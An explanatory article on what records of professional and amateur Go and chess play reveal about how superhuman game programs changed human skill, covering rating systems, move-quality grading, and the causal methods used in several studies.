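# What game-playing communities reveal about AI uplift to ordinary human skill

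## How can AI's effect on human skill be measured in games?

Computer programs now play chess, Go, poker and backgammon better than any human. People have kept competing against each other, mostly without help at the board, and they train with the programs. Their games therefore form a long record of what happens to human skill once a stronger machine is available. Researchers who study AI in fields such as biology and cybersecurity ask a closely related question about what they call uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other resources such as books and teachers.

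In backgammon, TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained in the early 1990s by having it play itself, came close to the best humans, and its successors passed them by about the end of that decade. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and later engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves) soon became much stronger than human players. In Go, AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no Go champion of Lee's calibre had lost a match to a computer before. In poker, Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player table in 2019. Poker players train with solvers, programs that compute strategies close to an equilibrium. In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy is one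 that no opponent can exploit.

Much of the value of these games for research comes from their records. For *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used a modern program to grade 749,190 moves that 1,241 professional Go players made between 2015 and 2019, including moves from before any such program was on the market. Few professions could supply similar data. Chess archives are even larger. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, drew on about 200 million amateur games from a single internet server. Poker records are less complete because players who fold usually keep their cards hidden, so an outsider cannot tell how good the decision was.

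The strong programs also arrived on known dates, and in Go they arrived for reasons unrelated to how people were playing. DeepMind chose Go for its complexity, and Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela, the first publicly available program above the human level, had no interest in playing Go himself. If the programs had appeared in response to a boom in Go, their effect would be hard to separate from the boom's. The effect of programs is harder to isolate in chess. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) finds that elite play improved in the late 1990s and again in the late 2010s, but the first improvement coincided with the spread of personal computers and the internet, which gave players much more than an engine.

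### Playing with a program and learning from one

Neither professional Go players nor tournament chess players may consult a program during a match. This makes it possible to separate retained skill, which is how well a person does unaided after training with AI, from assisted performance, which is how well a person does with AI's help. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player of 2020, has described studying with a program since 2017, looking at its suggested moves and the winning probability it gives each one. During a match, Shin can use only what he has learned from that study. Choi and colleagues therefore attribute changes in the quality of tournament moves to changes in the players themselves.

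How well people play alone is a poor guide to how well they play with AI. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2022) found that in chess competitions where people play together with engines, success was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how good the humans had been on their own.

Two qualifications apply to the tournament record. Players sometimes cheat, especially online, so some moves that look like skill are assisted. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) showed in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* that their measure of move quality could detect a real case from a match between Go professionals. More importantly for what follows, the ban covers only the hours of play, so most professionals go back to using the program at home. Tournament games therefore show what players can do without the program in front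 of them, but not how long the skill would last if they lost access to it for good.

Retained skill could also be memorisation. A Go player might learn the program's usual openings by heart without understanding anything new. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this by examining the moves players made just after an opponent had departed from the sequence the program would play, when a memorised sequence no longer helps. Those moves had improved too, so memorisation explains at most part of the improvement.

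### An average can hide most of what matters

"Players got better" can mean several things. Suppose five players score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on an absolute test of skill, and a certain task requires a score of 75. The invented figures below show three ways the average could rise by ten points.

| | Scores | Average | Gap between best and worst | Best score | Players at 75 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
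| Before AI | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 1 |
| Everyone gains 10 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70 | 40 | 90 | 2 |
| Only the two weakest gain | 70, 70, 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| Only the two strongest gain | 40, 50, 60, 95, 105 | 70 | 65 | 105 | 2 |

When only the weakest players gain, the skill gap halves but nobody new can do the task. When everyone gains equally, the gap stays the same and the number of capable people doubles. Tournament players care mostly about the gap, since winning depends on being better than the opponent. For a task that only requires reaching a fixed level of performance, the number of capable people, shown in the last column, matters more. A narrower skill gap therefore doesn't show that more people can reach that level, and an increase in the number who can doesn't show that the gap has narrowed.

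### What a rating can and cannot show

The obvious place to look for improvement is the Elo rating, the number that chess players use to describe their strength. The system turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For player A against player B the formula is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A player rated 2000 leads one rated 1800 by 200 points, and 200 divided by 400 is 0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games, perhaps with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

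After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Under the regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, $K$ is 20 for most established players below 2400. Our 2000-rated player gains about 5 points for beating the 1800-rated one, but loses about 5 for a draw and about 15 for a defeat.

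Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, and this has an awkward consequence. Suppose both players train with an engine and each improves by an amount worth 100 points. The difference in their true strength is

$$(2000 + 100) - (1800 + 100) = 200$$

which is what it was before. The stronger player still scores 76%, the updates still cancel out on average, and the published ratings stay at 2000 and 1800. Yet each of the two would now score about 64% against their former self. The same holds for a whole population: if everyone improves equally, no rating moves. A flat rating list is what one would see if engines had taught people nothing, and also what one would see if engines had taught everybody a great deal.

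Telling these cases apart requires an outcome that shows more than who finished ahead of whom. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, use draws, which are more common between strong players and became more frequent in tournament chess after 2020. Draws can't be used this way in Go, because its games almost never end in one.

Ratings have other weaknesses as a measure of skill. They depend on the pool of players who play each other. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, put the chess world champion at close to 2,900, and Choi and colleagues put the best human Go players at around 3,800, but these ratings can't be compared because the two pools never play a common game. The scale can also drift, and officials can change it. In March 2024, FIDE made a one-time correction because of worries that ratings had deflated.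 Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that it added 120 points at a rating of 1700 and nothing from 2000 upwards. Anyone who plotted weaker players' ratings without knowing this could mistake the correction for a sudden improvement in skill.

### Move quality

The alternative is to ignore results and grade the moves. Suppose a player's winning chances are 60% if she plays the engine's best move, but she plays a different one and the engine's estimate is now 52%. Her move lowered her chances by 8 percentage points. If her other fourteen moves in the opening all matched the engine's best move, her average loss over the fifteen moves would be 8/15, or about half a percentage point per move.

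Choi and colleagues measure Go players in essentially this way over each player's first fifteen moves, writing the loss as a negative number so that zero is perfect. The average in their data is about −2, a substantial loss once it accumulates over a game. Chess researchers often use centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn's value, and in poker and backgammon the natural unit is expected winnings. Unlike a rating, move quality does not depend on how well anyone else plays, so every player's average loss can shrink if everyone improves.

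The method needs a program that is stronger than the players it grades. Shin and colleagues (2020) point out that a program of only human strength could not reliably measure human improvement, since it would miss the better moves as often as the players do. They also prefer measuring the size of the loss to counting how often players match the program's top choice. A count treats a slightly worse move the same as a blunder. However, a few blunders dominate the average loss. Among the Korean professionals in that study, the mean loss per move was 3.49 percentage points, while the median was only 1.68.

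These measurements, though, rely on an engine to judge the moves. Anderson and colleagues stress that even very strong chess engines cannot guarantee that their preferred move is best, and an engine may mark down a move that leads to exactly the same result. An engine's "winning chance" also differs from the chance that a particular person would beat a particular opponent. A move that is slightly worse against perfect play may set a problem that most people fail to solve, but the engine will still record a drop in winning chance.

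Grading moves with the same program that players trained with is also somewhat circular. Choi and colleagues graded moves with Leela Zero, which professionals had been using for training. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from players copying Leela Zero's choices in positions where another move was just as good. The study partly addresses this by showing that higher-graded play is associated with winning more games, and the 2023 work by Shin and colleagues graded moves with a different program, KataGo. Such copying is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but small differences in move quality warrant some caution.

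Moves can be judged with certainty only near the end of a chess game, because computers have completely solved positions with up to six pieces on the board. A table lists the result of each position with perfect play. Anderson and colleagues count a move as an error only if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. This method can't assess most of the game, which the table doesn't cover.

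Their results also show that players of every strength make more errors in hard positions, which complicates every measure of move quality. They measure the danger of a position by the share of legal moves that are errors. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, erred more often in positions where 90% of the moves were errors than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. The average loss can therefore change because the positions changed. If engine training leads people into sharper openings, they may become more skilful and still have a worse average. In Go, losses also vary with the phase of the game. The 2020 study by Shin and colleagues found small losses in the opening, larger ones in the middle, where the stones interact more, and smaller ones again towards the end. It is therefore sensible to compare openings with openings, though even this does not fully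 hold difficulty constant.

### Separating the program's effect from everything else

Suppose that move quality improved after a strong program came out. To know how much of the improvement is due to the program, we would need to know how the same players would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so the methods below are different ways of guessing it.

A before-and-after comparison uses players' earlier performance to estimate how they would have performed without AI. *Impact evaluation in practice*, a 2011 World Bank textbook, calls this kind of estimate a "counterfeit" and gives the example of farmers who receive loans for fertiliser. Their rice yield rises from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare, but the loans added more than 100 kilograms if there was a drought that year, and less if the weather improved. Outside events can distort comparisons in games too. A major improvement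 in chess engines came in September 2020, during a pandemic that was keeping players away from tournaments. Before-and-after evidence is much more convincing when the earlier trend is long and flat and the break is sharp, which is why researchers plot many years of play before the program's arrival.

Another method is to compare people who use AI with people who don't, but self-selection can bias the comparison because the two groups may have differed beforehand. A chess player who pays for an engine and studies with it every evening is probably more ambitious than one who doesn't, and would probably have improved faster even without it.

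Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by subtracting the change among people who did not get the program from the change among people who did. In the World Bank textbook's invented example, households that joined a health insurance scheme cut their yearly medical spending from $14.4 to $7.8, while spending in the other households rose from $20.6 to $21.8. A before-and-after comparison gives a saving of $6.6. Comparing the two groups afterwards gives about $14, but the households that joined were already spending about $6 less before the scheme began. Difference-in-differences adds the $1.2 rise that the joiners apparently avoided to their $6.6 cut, for a saving of $7.8.

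The Cold War created such a comparison in chess. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union had practically no access until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka compare how the two groups developed. Elo ratings are quite suitable here, despite the problems described above, because Western and Soviet players met often enough at international tournaments to make the difference between their ratings meaningful. The ratings shift if only one group improves, but once both have computers, they don't show any further improvement the groups share.

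The method is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the program. No one can prove this, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic difference before 1977, a Western advantage while only the West had computers, and convergence after 1989. That pattern is hard to explain by a general Western advantage in wealth or training, because that advantage would have had to appear and disappear on the same dates.

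The comparison measures access to computers, since nobody knows which players owned one. If half of the Western players had trained with a computer and gained 20 points each, the regional average would have risen by only 10. The effect is harder to measure in Go because the programs reached everyone at about the same time. Choi and colleagues compare players under 27 with older ones, expecting the younger players to have taken up the programs more eagerly. Older players used them too, so the result measures how much more the young gained and understates what the programs did for either group.

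Randomly assigning access to the program would remove most of these difficulties, because ambition and talent would then differ between the groups only by chance. None of these studies of tournament play did this, but they partly compensate with very large numbers of decisions and players who can be followed for years.

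## How much better did the strongest Go and chess players become?

Professional Go players made clearly better opening moves once they could study with superhuman programs. It is much less certain that they improved in the rest of the game. The best chess players improved too, but so gradually that it is hard to attribute their improvement to any particular engine.

### Seventy years of professional Go

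The longest record comes from the 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, because their earlier work suggested this was where players had learned from AI. Each move scores 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gives up by KataGo's estimate, so a move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100.

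The mix of professional players changed a great deal over seven decades, and the arrival of a few strong newcomers could be mistaken for general progress. Shin and colleagues therefore estimated an effect for each year while allowing each player a different average level of play.

The average quality of professionals' moves stayed nearly flat for 66 years, then rose steeply. The researchers had expected more improvement before 2016, when professionals were already learning from books, past games and long group discussions. After the superhuman programs arrived, most moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the player gives away about 18 points less in total. The opponent has improved too, and also gives away less.

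Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game diverged from all the previous games in their database. They found the first move that made the sequence of moves new and subtracted its number from 60, so a game that became new at the tenth move scores 50. This score tends to fall over the years because the number of past games keeps growing. It rose sharply after the programs arrived, which means that players were diverging from past games earlier.

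The disadvantage of breaking with precedent also shrank. Before AI, the move that did so was about 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse, because these new moves had improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI may have improved decisions by encouraging people to try new things, but they leave open whether novelty caused the better play. Their figures give only limited support for this idea. Each game has one such move among the 60, so its extra improvement adds less than 0.01 points to the average move. If novelty explains much of the gain, it must do so through the unfamiliar positions that follow, which this calculation does not test.

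### The first thirty moves

Choi and colleagues looked more closely at the years around February 2017, when Leela became available. They graded 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 games. Before the release, professionals gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chance per move. Afterwards they gave up about 0.756 points less, or roughly 30%. Over each player's fifteen moves, the total loss fell from about 37 points to 26.

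That average understates where the players ended up, because they kept improving. Before the release, their moves had been improving by 0.007 points per quarter, and that rate rose by 0.116 points per quarter afterwards. The gain peaked at about 1.3 points per move. Serious mistakes, meaning moves that lost ten points or more, fell by about a third, and the worst single drop in a game shrank by 22%.

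Players of every level benefited. Move quality improved by up to 44.8% among the top tenth of professionals and by up to 49.3% among the bottom fifth. Each percentage is relative to how much that group's moves were losing before. At the peak, even the best players, who had no human teacher above them, cut their losses from opening moves by nearly half.

Age made more of a difference. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Younger players' win rate against older opponents also rose from 53.1% to 58.5%, but about 2.4 percentage points of advantage remain after Choi and colleagues account for rankings and other differences.

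The evidence suggests that the programs caused most of this improvement. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program with an Elo rating just below 2,000, far weaker than the best humans. They also found larger gains in China and South Korea than in Japan, where players adopted the new programs more slowly.

The 2020 study by Shin and colleagues, which covers 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals, narrows the timing further. The professionals' play barely changed after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, when they could see its games but could not use it. Their play improved markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs let them explore any position and see how the program judged it. Shin and colleagues conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning to learn from it. This may be right, but players gained access to the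 program and to its reasoning at the same time. Perhaps having a superhuman program to practice against was much more useful than reading a few dozen of its games.

The same study includes a small comparison group of Korean professionals who were doing military service when the programs came out and could not study with them. These players did not improve, which is some evidence against the idea that everybody was getting better anyway. However, they presumably had less time for Go of any kind, so lack of access to the programs may not be the only reason.

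### New patterns and less variety

Much of opening theory in Go consists of *joseki*, standard sequences in a corner of the board that are supposed to leave both sides with a fair result. Players had refined them over centuries without any way to measure how fair they were. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines how professionals used these patterns between 2003 and 2021. Its database holds about 15 million moves from nearly 70,000 games, but the analysis covers only the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

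Use of the old favourite patterns fell sharply. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before 2017, and its share then rose to as much as 18.7%. By the program's own estimates, the new patterns also gave the two sides more equal chances. So within a few years, professionals replaced established knowledge with something better.

They also converged on fewer patterns. For fifteen years the four most common had made up between 8% and 13% of the total, and their share now rose to 37%. A broader measure of concentration adds up the squared share of every pattern:

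$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If players used 200 patterns equally often, $H$ would be 200 × (1/200)², or 0.005, and with 20 equally common patterns it would be 0.05. The actual figure rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so by this measure the working repertoire shrank to about a tenth of its former size.

This is compatible with the finding that games now depart from known sequences of moves earlier, because the two measures concern different things. Shin and colleagues looked at the order of moves over the whole board, and a handful of corner patterns can combine into many new games. A pattern can also be new compared with past play even if everyone now uses it.

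The strongest players changed the most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals, against 52.6% for the bottom tenth. In the corner study, Choi and colleagues argue that it takes great skill to understand why a program's moves work, because the program does not explain them. Top players may also spend more time with the programs, but nobody has data on individual use. Adopting the program's patterns is different from playing better, though, and the weaker professionals gained slightly more in move quality, as we saw.

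### Did the players only memorise openings?

All this strengthens the suspicion that professionals mostly memorised the program's openings and played no better than before once a game departed from them.

Much of the evidence is consistent with players learning specific moves that the program recommended. Their moves matched its first choice more often after 2017. Agreement with the first choice rose 3.1 percentage points more among young players than among older ones, but agreement with the top five choices rose only 1.8 points more. Professionals also began to spend less time on the corner patterns and more on later stages, where they can no longer rely on preparation.

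The phase of the game matters even more. In the 2020 study, Shin and colleagues found that losses fell in the first 50 moves but did not visibly change between moves 51 and 140. Professionals lose the most in those later moves, so they had plenty of room to improve there.

Choi and colleagues found something similar when they compared young and old players. The additional gain of the young was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. Since the longer stretch includes the first 30 moves, rough arithmetic puts the difference over the remaining 150 at about 0.02 points:

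$$\frac{180 \times 0.050 - 30 \times 0.203}{150} \approx 0.02$$

This difference suggests that whatever the young learned faster, they mostly used early in the game. Both groups used the programs, so the difference doesn't rule out that players also improved later in the game.

Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation hypothesis in several ways in 2023. Besides testing replies to unexpected moves, as described earlier, they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the data. The quality of the remaining moves still improved after the programs arrived.

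The researchers then divided the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so no one could have memorised the best move for the whole board position. The quality of play still improved in the blocks covering moves 21 to 50.

Finally, they checked whether players were just copying the program's new moves. They generated 600,000 moves of AI play and added them to the database as if they had been played just before AlphaGo. If players were copying, many of their new moves should have stopped counting as new, but the trend hardly changed.

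These tests are quite convincing evidence that players weren't reciting long sequences, but weaker evidence against a looser kind of memory. A corner pattern can recur when the rest of the board is unfamiliar, and a player who remembers the program's second choice will count as having departed from it. Still, the player has to judge which pattern suits the rest of the board, which makes it difficult to separate remembering from understanding. The measured gains in quality run only to about move 50, and there is no comparable evidence for the long middle of the game, so I wouldn't extend this reading beyond the opening.

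### Harder positions in the middle of the game

Professionals changed how they play the middle game, even though their average losses there did not visibly fall. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how entangled a position is. They treat the board as a network of connected groups of stones and areas that neither side controls yet. To see how strongly two of these depend on each other, they add a stone at random and check whether KataGo's predictions of who will own them shift together. Links also weaken with distance.

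Their measure, which they call tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. It describes how strongly a disturbance in one place spreads to the others. In the simple case where $n$ groups all affect each other with strength $w$,

$$\lambda_1 = (n-1)w$$

so two groups give a tension of $w$ and four give $3w$. When tension is high, a player cannot settle one fight without thinking about several others.

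Cerioli and colleagues calculated tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. It stayed roughly level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. Bret Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) has a similar chronology for openings. Cerioli and colleagues report Beheim's finding that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised.

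The early start is hard to explain by AI alone. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with the first programs of Crazy Stone's type. But professionals showed no improvement after the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so it is hard to see what they would have learned from its weaker predecessors. Some of the rise probably has other causes, and AI may have accelerated a change of style that was already under way.

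Higher tension does not mean better play, either. Beginners produce the most tension, because they start messy fights and leave weak groups all over the board, and tension falls steadily as amateurs get stronger. Professionals create tension differently, by keeping several distant parts of the board unsettled at once, much as the programs do.

They play these positions less well than the programs do. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points of the final score, and stopped counting once one side's chance of winning passed 90%. In 200 professional games from after 2016, players made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in moves 80 to 150, and approached 15% around moves 170 to 190. Across all the positions counted, their error rate was 4.4%, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of engines. Fatigue and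 lack of time may explain part of the rise in human errors during the game.

The title's claim that AI taught people to *handle* complexity goes further than the data. Professionals now enter more complex positions, but without matching error rates from before 2016, we can't tell whether they handle them better than their predecessors would have. They may, since harder positions can raise the average loss and hide an improvement. Testing this would require grading games from both periods for difficulty and quality together.

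### Chess players improved more gradually

In chess, Bilalić followed the 20 highest-rated players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the 20 best players under 20 and the 20 best over 65. The data contain 11.6 million moves, about half of them by these players' opponents. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, graded moves 11 to 60 of each game. The main measure was accuracy, which reflects how much a player's moves reduce their chance of winning. It gives little weight to a careless move in a position already won, unlike a simple count of centipawns lost.

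The study's introduction describes the two bursts of improvement mentioned earlier and links the second to engines based on neural networks, but its results differ. The top 20 players' accuracy was fairly level until the mid to late 1990s, rose until the early 2010s, and then flattened and fell slightly. A statistical search for sudden breaks in their accuracy found none.

The juniors did make a clear jump around 1999, and they kept improving afterwards. This fits with other signs that young players were learning faster. In 1958, Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at 15 and a half. Nobody younger earned the title until 1991, but by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. The study cannot separate the effect of engines from that of personal computers and the internet.

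The break in the seniors' trend came in the mid-2010s, but newer engines may not be the cause. Many of the top 20 seniors did not play every year, so the data are thin. The group also changes as people turn 65, and a stronger generation may have reached that age.

Across the whole period, the accuracy of the top 20 had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine, compared with 0.57 for juniors and 0.52 for seniors. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because engines got stronger over those 37 years and almost anything else that grew over the same period would correlate with them too.

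One likely reason neural networks produced a jump in Go but not in elite chess is that Go players had more to learn from them. The best available chess engine was rated 2712 in 2002 and 2872 in 2006, about the level of the best humans, so by the late 2010s professionals had been studying with superhuman engines for more than a decade. Go players went from programs they could beat easily to programs they could not beat within about two years. Another possible reason is that Bilalić left out the first ten moves, because most players at this level know them by heart. The chess results may therefore miss some of what players learned about openings.

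Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, called DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program AlphaZero a "hero" and said it had made him a very different player. He began to sacrifice pieces more readily for long-term advantages, and he went 125 games without a loss from July 2018 to October 2020. His accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among the best of his career but did not quite reach his 2012–2013 peak. As with tension in Go, an engine can change how someone plays without much change in the measured quality of their moves.

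### A match against KataGo with a two-stone start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one, starting with two stones. In ordinary Go, Black moves first and White receives bonus points in return. With a two-stone start, the weaker side has two stones on the board before the opponent's first move, which gives it in effect a free extra move.

The match was therefore not played on equal terms, and the result does not mean that people have caught up. According to Choi and colleagues, the best professionals have no chance in even games against modern programs, whose Elo ratings are far above 4,000, compared with about 3,800 for the top humans. When one side wins every game, it is hard to tell how large the gap is, so games with a head start are more informative. If a player could win about half of a long series with a two-stone head start, two stones would be a fair measure of the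 remaining gap.

That distance also depends on the time limits and the program's hardware. A program generally plays better when it can examine more continuations, which takes more time or faster hardware. People need time to work through complicated fights, where professionals make most of their errors. A two-stone handicap that is enough in a slow game may not be enough in a fast one, so a handicap result applies only to the time limits and hardware of that match.

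Three games are also very few. Ignoring the order of the games, a player with a fixed chance $p$ of winning each one will finish with a 2–1 score with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)$$

A player who would win half of all such games has about a 38% chance of winning exactly two out of three, and so does a player who would win four out of five. Even a player who would win only 30% of them would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time.

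## Did ordinary tournament players improve as well?

Most tournament players are far weaker than the professionals discussed so far. About 85% of rated chess players are below 2000, according to FIDE. Ordinary tournament players have probably improved too, but it is hard to say by how much. A study of the first chess computers finds a small gain that holds up well under testing. A study of the years since 2020 implies a gain more than ten times as large, but that figure depends on one interpretation of a rise in draws.

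### The first chess computers

Gaessler and Piezunka followed more than 20,000 players through about half a million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. The weakest were rated around 1800, the level of a serious club player. They compared Western players, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who had to wait until 1989.

The study compares each player's rating with the same player's rating in other years. In simplified form, the model is

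$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta \cdot \text{access}_{it} + \text{age}_{it} + \delta_t$$

$y_{it}$ is the rating of player $i$ in year $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is that player's usual level. The age term controls for the typical rise and decline over a career, and $\delta_t$ for changes that affected everyone in a given year. Access equals 1 if the player lived where chess computers were on sale, so $\beta$ is the gain from having them available.

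The average gain was about 11 rating points, which raises a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. Since this average includes players who never owned a computer, those who trained seriously with one probably gained more. According to a 1987 survey, about 1.5 million of an estimated 9 million West German players already owned one, though ownership was probably more common among tournament players.

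Other measures mostly give similar results. When Western and Soviet players met, access to computers raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, more than an 11-point rating lead would normally give. Average centipawn loss fell by only about 0.4, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The fall was clearer, at about 0.7, in games played as White. Early computers opened the same way every time they had White, so their owners usually took White themselves and would be expected to benefit most when playing it. However, the difference between the colours is statistically uncertain.

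The collapse of the Soviet Union changed much more than the supply of chess computers, so Soviet players could have caught up after 1989 for other reasons. A comparison within the same region and year is more convincing. Chess computers went from amateur level at best to grandmaster level, so in most years some players were weaker than the best machine on sale and others were stronger. Gaessler and Piezunka found that the gain was concentrated among the players who were weaker than the machine. When they repeated the analysis as if the machines had been 250 or 500 rating points stronger, the effect shrank and often disappeared. A general improvement in Western chess would probably not have followed the machines' strength this closely.

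This test is awkward because it sorts players by rating, which is also the outcome. Centipawn loss has less of this problem and shows a similar pattern.

The machine had to be stronger than its user because, according to the researchers, players learn from replies they did not foresee. Someone who can already predict the computer's moves learns little from playing it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, the researchers' summary for general readers, compares this to a grammar checker, which helps non-native speakers more than native ones.

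The machines also helped most where human opponents were scarce. An increase of one standard deviation in a country's number of chess events per player cut the gain by about a quarter. Players with access to the machines entered fewer tournaments, presumably because they could practise at home.

### Why computer training left a gap

Chess computers don't blunder from tiredness or distraction as people do, so a player who trains mainly against a machine gets less practice at punishing human mistakes.

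Gaessler and Piezunka counted an opponent's move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was in the worst tenth. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to computers and by 29.6 points for players with access.

Players with access gained about 9% less from an opponent's blunder than players without access, but they still won more often whether or not the opponent blundered. The researchers conclude that players did not learn to exploit human mistakes, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Part of the 9% difference may also be a ceiling effect, because a player who is already more likely to win has less to gain from a mistake.

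### How a rise in draws became a rise in strength

Ben-Moshe and Genesove analyzed 3.9 million classical games played from 2015 to 2023 between players rated at least 1500. The share of games that ended in a draw rose from about 24% in the five years before Covid to about 28% between September 2021 and November 2023. The median rating barely changed, falling from 1951 to 1928. Because stronger players draw more often, the economists infer that a given rating now indicates a stronger player.

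The paper first estimates the draw rate for each pair of ratings in each period. Before Covid, two players rated 2000 drew about 30% of their games, and two players rated 2200 drew about 35%. After Covid, two players rated 2000 also drew about 35%. Judged only by games between equally rated players, someone rated 2000 after Covid resembles someone rated 2200 before it.

The conversion also has to work for games between unequal players. The economists therefore look for a single straight-line formula, applied to both players' ratings, that makes the pre-Covid draw rates match the post-Covid ones as closely as possible over all pairings. The best fit is

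$$f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R$$

For a rating of 2000 this gives 559.9 + 1584.0, or about 2144. For 1700 it gives 559.9 + 1346.4, or about 1906.

When White was rated 2100 and Black 1900, about 22% of games were drawn before Covid and 26% afterwards. The formula converts these ratings to 2223 and 2065. Interpolating between the published estimates suggests that players with those ratings drew about 26% of their games before Covid, so the formula works well here. It works less well for two players rated 2000, because two players rated 2144 drew only about 33% of their games before Covid. When the economists fit the formula to equal pairings alone, 2000 becomes 2179 instead of 2144. Another reasonable way of weighting the games gives 2128, so the 144-point figure is approximate.

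The economists fitted the formula only to draws, but it also accounts for over 90% of the change in White's wins and in Black's wins. This check is useful but not fully independent, because the three probabilities must add up to 100%.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove also tested whether different people had started playing, by looking at pairs of players who met with the same colours both before and after Covid. At given ratings, these pairs also drew about 4 percentage points more often after Covid. A keen minority did not pull ahead of everyone else, since players' expected ranks three years later differed by at most 0.2 percentile points from the pre-Covid pattern.

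Ratings could stay the same because the extra draws replaced wins for both sides. If a player's chances of winning and losing each fall by 2 percentage points and the chance of a draw rises by 4, the expected score is unchanged, and so is the expected change in rating.

### Small changes in draws, large changes in rating

The conversion from draw rates to rating points is less reliable for weaker players. The draw rate between two players rated 1700 rose by only 2.4 percentage points, about half the rise between two players rated 2000. Yet the formula gives the 1700-rated player a larger improvement, 206 points compared with 144 for the 2000-rated player.

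This happens because draw rates hardly vary with strength at that level. Before Covid, players rated 1700 drew about 27% of their games against each other, and players rated 1900 drew about 29%, so one extra draw in a hundred games corresponds to roughly 100 rating points. Slightly more cautious play, or a fashion for quieter openings, could produce what looks like a big improvement. Between 2200 and 2300, an extra draw in a hundred corresponds to only about 20 points. The estimate for a 1700-rated player is much less reliable than the one for a 2000-rated player.

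The draw rate at fixed ratings was already rising by about 0.2 percentage points a year before Covid. The midpoints of the two periods are roughly five years apart, so this trend would account for about 1 of the 4 points. Among pairs who met repeatedly, the earlier trend was about 0.4 points a year, which would account for about half of the rise. These figures are rough, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove find a distinct jump on top of the trend, though it is smaller than the total rise.

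### Did the players change, or their ratings?

A 1700-rated player in 2022 could be stronger than one in 2018 even if nobody had learned anything, because the rating scale may have changed. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, an analysis for FIDE, Sonas (2024) found that players with a 200-point lead had scored only 68% over the previous five years, rather than the 76% predicted by the rating formula. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the ratings implied.

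Sonas blames the way players get their first ratings. Many newcomers start too low and take points from established players, who become underrated and take points from their next opponents. The problem had been growing for about 15 years, and Covid made it worse. The drift lowers ratings most at the bottom of the scale, which could help explain why the draw-based formula shows the largest gains among weaker players.

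Deflation alone cannot explain the extra draws, because lowering people's ratings does not make them draw more often. The overall draw rate rose, and among pairs who met with the same colours in both periods it rose from 29.7% to 34.4%, while their average rating hardly changed. Something about the play must have changed as well. Deflation mainly affects estimates of how many rating points the change is worth and who gained most.

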